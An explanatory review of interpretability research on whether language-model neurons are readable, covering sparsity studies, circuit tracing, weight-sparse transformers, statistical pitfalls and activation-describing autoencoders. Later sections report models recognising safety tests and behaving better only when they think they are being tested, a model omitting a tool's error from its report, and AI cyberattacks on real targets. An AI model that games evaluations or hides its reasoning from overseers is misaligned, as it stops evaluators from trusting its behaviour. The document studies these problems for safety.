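The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with experiments that depend less on a rater's judgement. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description of only these strong activations could therefore cover most of what a neuron does.

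This result agrees with earlier work from another group. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. But sparse activity doesn't show that neurons are readable, because a neuron that responded to five rare features would also be inactive most of the time.

A small rise in loss can also mean a larger drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a sparse autoencoder into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage in Tigges and colleagues' experiment is probably much smaller. But if doubling the computing power used in training lowered the loss by 3 percent, a rise of 2.9 percent would undo nearly one doubling.

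To find out what each neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron mainly represented Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

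AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model, the judge, used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test. If a description wrongly said that the Colorado neuron responds to all American states, the judge could still tell its passages from random ones, because few random passages mention any state. In ordinary use, most of the judge's detections could also be wrong. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, there would be about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

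Simulation is more demanding. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. For instance, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.008, a score of 73 percent would mean a repair of about 0.006. The measure leaves out weak activations and any damage that the best possible repair wouldn't fix. It also covers one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show whether the errors would stay small if simulations replaced thousands of neurons together.

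The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, though they could omit other triggers.

### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron that responds to unrelated passages can still have the same effect on the model's output in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when a prompt asks about a password-cracking program and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which is the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper, and the answer to the Gospel question. An automatic description based on the passages that activate the neuron doesn't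 mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap therefore used the J-lens to translate a neuron's output vector *w* into tokens. The J-lens is a linear map based on how changes at one layer affect later layers, averaged over many positions. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

This result bears directly on packing because a neuron that stored "cat" and "car" together in its output would have both in *w* and add both whenever it fired. The result doesn't rule out packing on the input side, where a neuron with one clear output could still have a confusing mixture of triggers. It also depends on the lens, which could miss a concept that tokens don't express well. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average used to compute the J-lens, and have developed a version that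 reduces the problem.

Shone and Dunlap answer two other objections to studying neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, although researchers had thought that the encoding of a concept changes from layer to layer. Facts do seem to be spread over many neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

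Readable neurons should also be useful, and the results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without extra training.

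### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons needed for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token. The same happened in every family of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

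| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Cammarata's claim is about whether each neuron has a recognisable job, so the numbers don't contradict it. But a person who understood every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to work out how 286,000 of them combine to predict a single token. Part of the increase may come from the method. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute error.

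The study also qualifies the figure from Goodfire. Besides the chosen experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them.

An expert's neurons may look more selective than they are, because the router sorts the tokens first. A neuron that receives only computer code will fire only on computer code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unknown whether this applies to Goodfire's model, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

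### Unusual text and looser definitions

Neurons may also be easier to describe on ordinary text than in the situations where people most need an explanation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. As a minimum standard, testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt. The description "fires on recipes" may pass every test on recipes without meeting that standard.

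Other critics object to how much Cammarata concludes from the evidence. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and works at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

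Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the November studies, which made predictions that could have failed. Nanda's objection is harder to answer, because the results depend on what counts as one job. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. In three open models, separate descriptions of these patterns matched the neurons' activations better than single descriptions did. Tigges and colleagues would call such patterns modes, and Cammarata might call them offshoots. Cammarata also acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

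### What would decide between the two diagnoses

Both diagnoses could be right about different parts of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects packing in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because packing everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the stream needs the space more. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has one clear job.

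The most useful evidence about the neurons themselves would show which functions share a neuron and why. Researchers could take neurons with two functions and mix those real pairs with pairs made by shuffling functions among neurons. If raters can't tell which pairs are real, the combinations are arbitrary, as packing predicts. If they nearly always can, that supports Cammarata's account of offshoots. The raters must not know which neuron each function came from, or they could invent a connection.

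Arbitrary combinations of neurons would still not prove superposition, because neurons can have mixed meanings without it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Better evidence would be a circuit like the one Cammarata and Olah thought they had found, in which later neurons recover a concept from a combination of neurons that individually mean something else. Researchers would have to find many such circuits in language models and show that blocking them changes the output.

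The claim that neurons are readable should be checked with harder versions of Goodfire's tests. The judge should have to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado, and the test text should include the unusual kinds critics have asked for. Researchers could also replace all the active neurons in a layer with simulations based on their descriptions, then do the same in several layers at once. If the model still predicted well, the descriptions would capture most of what those neurons do. inneratom-ai has announced a smaller step, a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

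## How much of a large model current explanations account for

Even if Cammarata is right that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, they would have a very long list of parts with short descriptions and would still need to work out what the parts do together. According to the third diagnosis of why large networks are opaque, they have too many parts and interactions for anyone to follow, and there is no known answer to check an explanation against.

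The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, and these form about 41 billion pairs. The neurons in many of these pairs probably have little effect on each other, but any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* treats explaining a model as a compression problem. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or one paragraph. That is one byte of explanation for every billion bytes of weights. This is a good argument against a single short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a long explanation that people consult a part at a time, as engineers do with aircraft manuals. Many weights probably store facts, and an explanation of how the model works could leave out most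 of those facts.

### Modular addition and a large model compared

Nanda and colleagues could explain the modular addition network almost completely because it met, or nearly met, four conditions that large language models mostly don't meet.

| Condition | Modular addition network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the latent variables | Yes: two numbers and their sum | Only for a few concepts |
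| Researchers can test every input | Yes: 12,769 questions | No: about 10⁵⁰ possible passages of just ten tokens |
| The explanation can replace the network | Mostly: formulas for 433 of 512 neurons raised the loss by 3 percent | Only for small parts |
| Researchers can rerun the training | Yes, many times | Rarely, because of the cost |

Researchers know which quantities the answer to an arithmetic problem depends on, but they have to guess which ones matter for predicting English text, and a network may use one that nobody has thought of. Planting a hidden variable in the text, as Jerpelea did, solves this problem only for that variable.

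Faster computers won't make it possible to test every passage. A sample can support an explanation of ordinary behaviour, but it provides little evidence about rare exceptions. If a model behaves differently on one passage in 10 million, a test on a million random passages has about a 90 percent chance of missing the difference.

Replacing many parts of a model at once fails, possibly because small errors add up, and Goodfire's researchers replaced only one neuron at a time. Repeated training is difficult mostly because it is expensive. Karkada and colleagues, for example, tested their account of the months by recalculating word vectors rather than by retraining Gemma.

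Small networks can still be hard to explain. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, presents networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on algorithmic tasks at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. The next one they studied closely has 432, and they have not fully explained it despite substantial effort. They chose the tasks themselves and can retrain networks this small with little compute, so the difficulty can't come from an unknown task or the compute needed for training.

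*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for explanations, which is to predict a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. If a network is wrong 5 percent of the time, 10,000 runs will typically give its error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Beating sampling would be most useful for rare failures, since it takes about a billion runs to observe a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. So far, ARC reports progress on untrained MLPs and on trained ones with two layers.

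### Tracing circuits in Claude

Overall estimates for large models are little more than guesses. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "maybe" 3 percent of how neural networks work is understood. It is unclear what this is a percentage of. The share of neurons with a good description could be high while the share of behaviours that anyone can explain is low.

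Circuit tracing gives a more concrete figure. Researchers train a second network, related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, they then estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They draw the strongest contributions as an attribution graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, its activations represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". The second line then ended in "a starving rabbit".

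The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and because a graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. They also warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features rather than the model's mechanism.

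### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues therefore trained transformers that should be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer, with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the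 models needed these parts.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

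Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, so the circuit treats it as flat.

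Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then produced it in the complete model by making the list longer. They could also make the model fail by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is better evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour that suggested it.

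Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them to match the best models. Each circuit they examined by hand took about a day, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

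*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, but that this was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M. So whether individual weights can be explained depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This is a promising way to study existing models, but they tested it on only two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

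### When explanations mislead

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of statistical tests they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

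Its simplest demonstration uses the language model BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 film reviews and looked for activations related to whether each review was positive. Some passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

If researchers run 1,000 tests with a 5 percent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these false correlations. The probe's success is harder to rule out this way, because even a random network gives different words different activations. A probe can learn that the activations for "terrible" go with negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

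One remedy is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and count only the difference. If a probe is right 80 percent of the time on the trained network and 70 percent on the random one, training accounts for at most the last 10 points. In the study's tests on probes, this control removed some false findings and made many others much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network to find out where the information appears, or use a copy from early in training to find out when it appears.

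But passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because several explanations may fit equally well. According to the study, this happens for two reasons. Many different probes or sets of features can fit the same data, a problem researchers can address by allowing only simple explanations. A network can also have several mechanisms that each produce the same output.

Suppose two attention heads both copy the right name, and either one is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters, even though the model fails when both are removed. If the researcher had already blocked the second head for another reason, the first would look essential. A researcher has to test the heads both separately and together to learn how they are related.

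Real networks do compensate for missing parts in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a related difficulty. Even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes change what it has learned about that concept by editing a different place.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer stated questions and tested on them. This standard is easier to meet than completeness, but accepting it means giving up the idea that there must be a single correct explanation.

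### Practical aims at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had adopted a similar attitude over the past year. It used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a clear result. The team felt it had learned little from six months of making sparse autoencoders more accurate, because nobody knew how accurate they needed to be.

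The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They needed to know which direction to change, but could do this without knowing how the model recognised a test.

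Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but work, and he recommended combining several methods. One critic objected in a comment on the team's announcement that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. The team still leaves room for exploratory research and does not rule out that complete explanations could succeed with more time.

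### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for describing activations in ordinary sentences. One language model turns an activation *h* into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Both models start as copies of the one under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable. Further training reduces the squared distance |*h* − *ĥ*|², so the text has to carry information about the activation.

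The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about grabbing a carrot, and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output.

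A more useful result came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. These examples strongly support the method because they are evidence from outside the network.

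The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but this doesn't work for claims about the model's internal processing.

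Researchers therefore compare the descriptions with other evidence. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool deliberately set to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's error. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question and influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

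The same approach can detect when a model represents a situation as a test but this doesn't appear in its answer. References to testing were more common in the descriptions for real safety tests than for ordinary use, and making the tests more realistic reduced these references. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. These checks support using the method to compare groups of transcripts, but they don't establish what the model represented in any single transcript.

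Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that a model trained to describe activations is a black box too. It can reveal what information another model contains without explaining how either model works. A description that doesn't mention a problem is weak evidence that there is none, because the reconstruction always misses part of the activation.

Acting on such partial knowledge can backfire. *The Story So Far* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, hoping to make it less aggressive. The model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had helped it avoid dangerous actions. The features' labels were probably accurate, but they didn't describe how later parts of the network used the features.

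### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that over the past year it too had moved away from seeking complete explanations. The team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that doesn't appear in their written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.

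Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write out may reveal less. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have also created a need to investigate why models acted as they did. These are good reasons to use incomplete tools now, but they aren't evidence that complete explanations are impossible.

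ARC still seeks mechanistic explanations of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this search an ambitious bet and plans to use the explanations to detect and correct misalignment.
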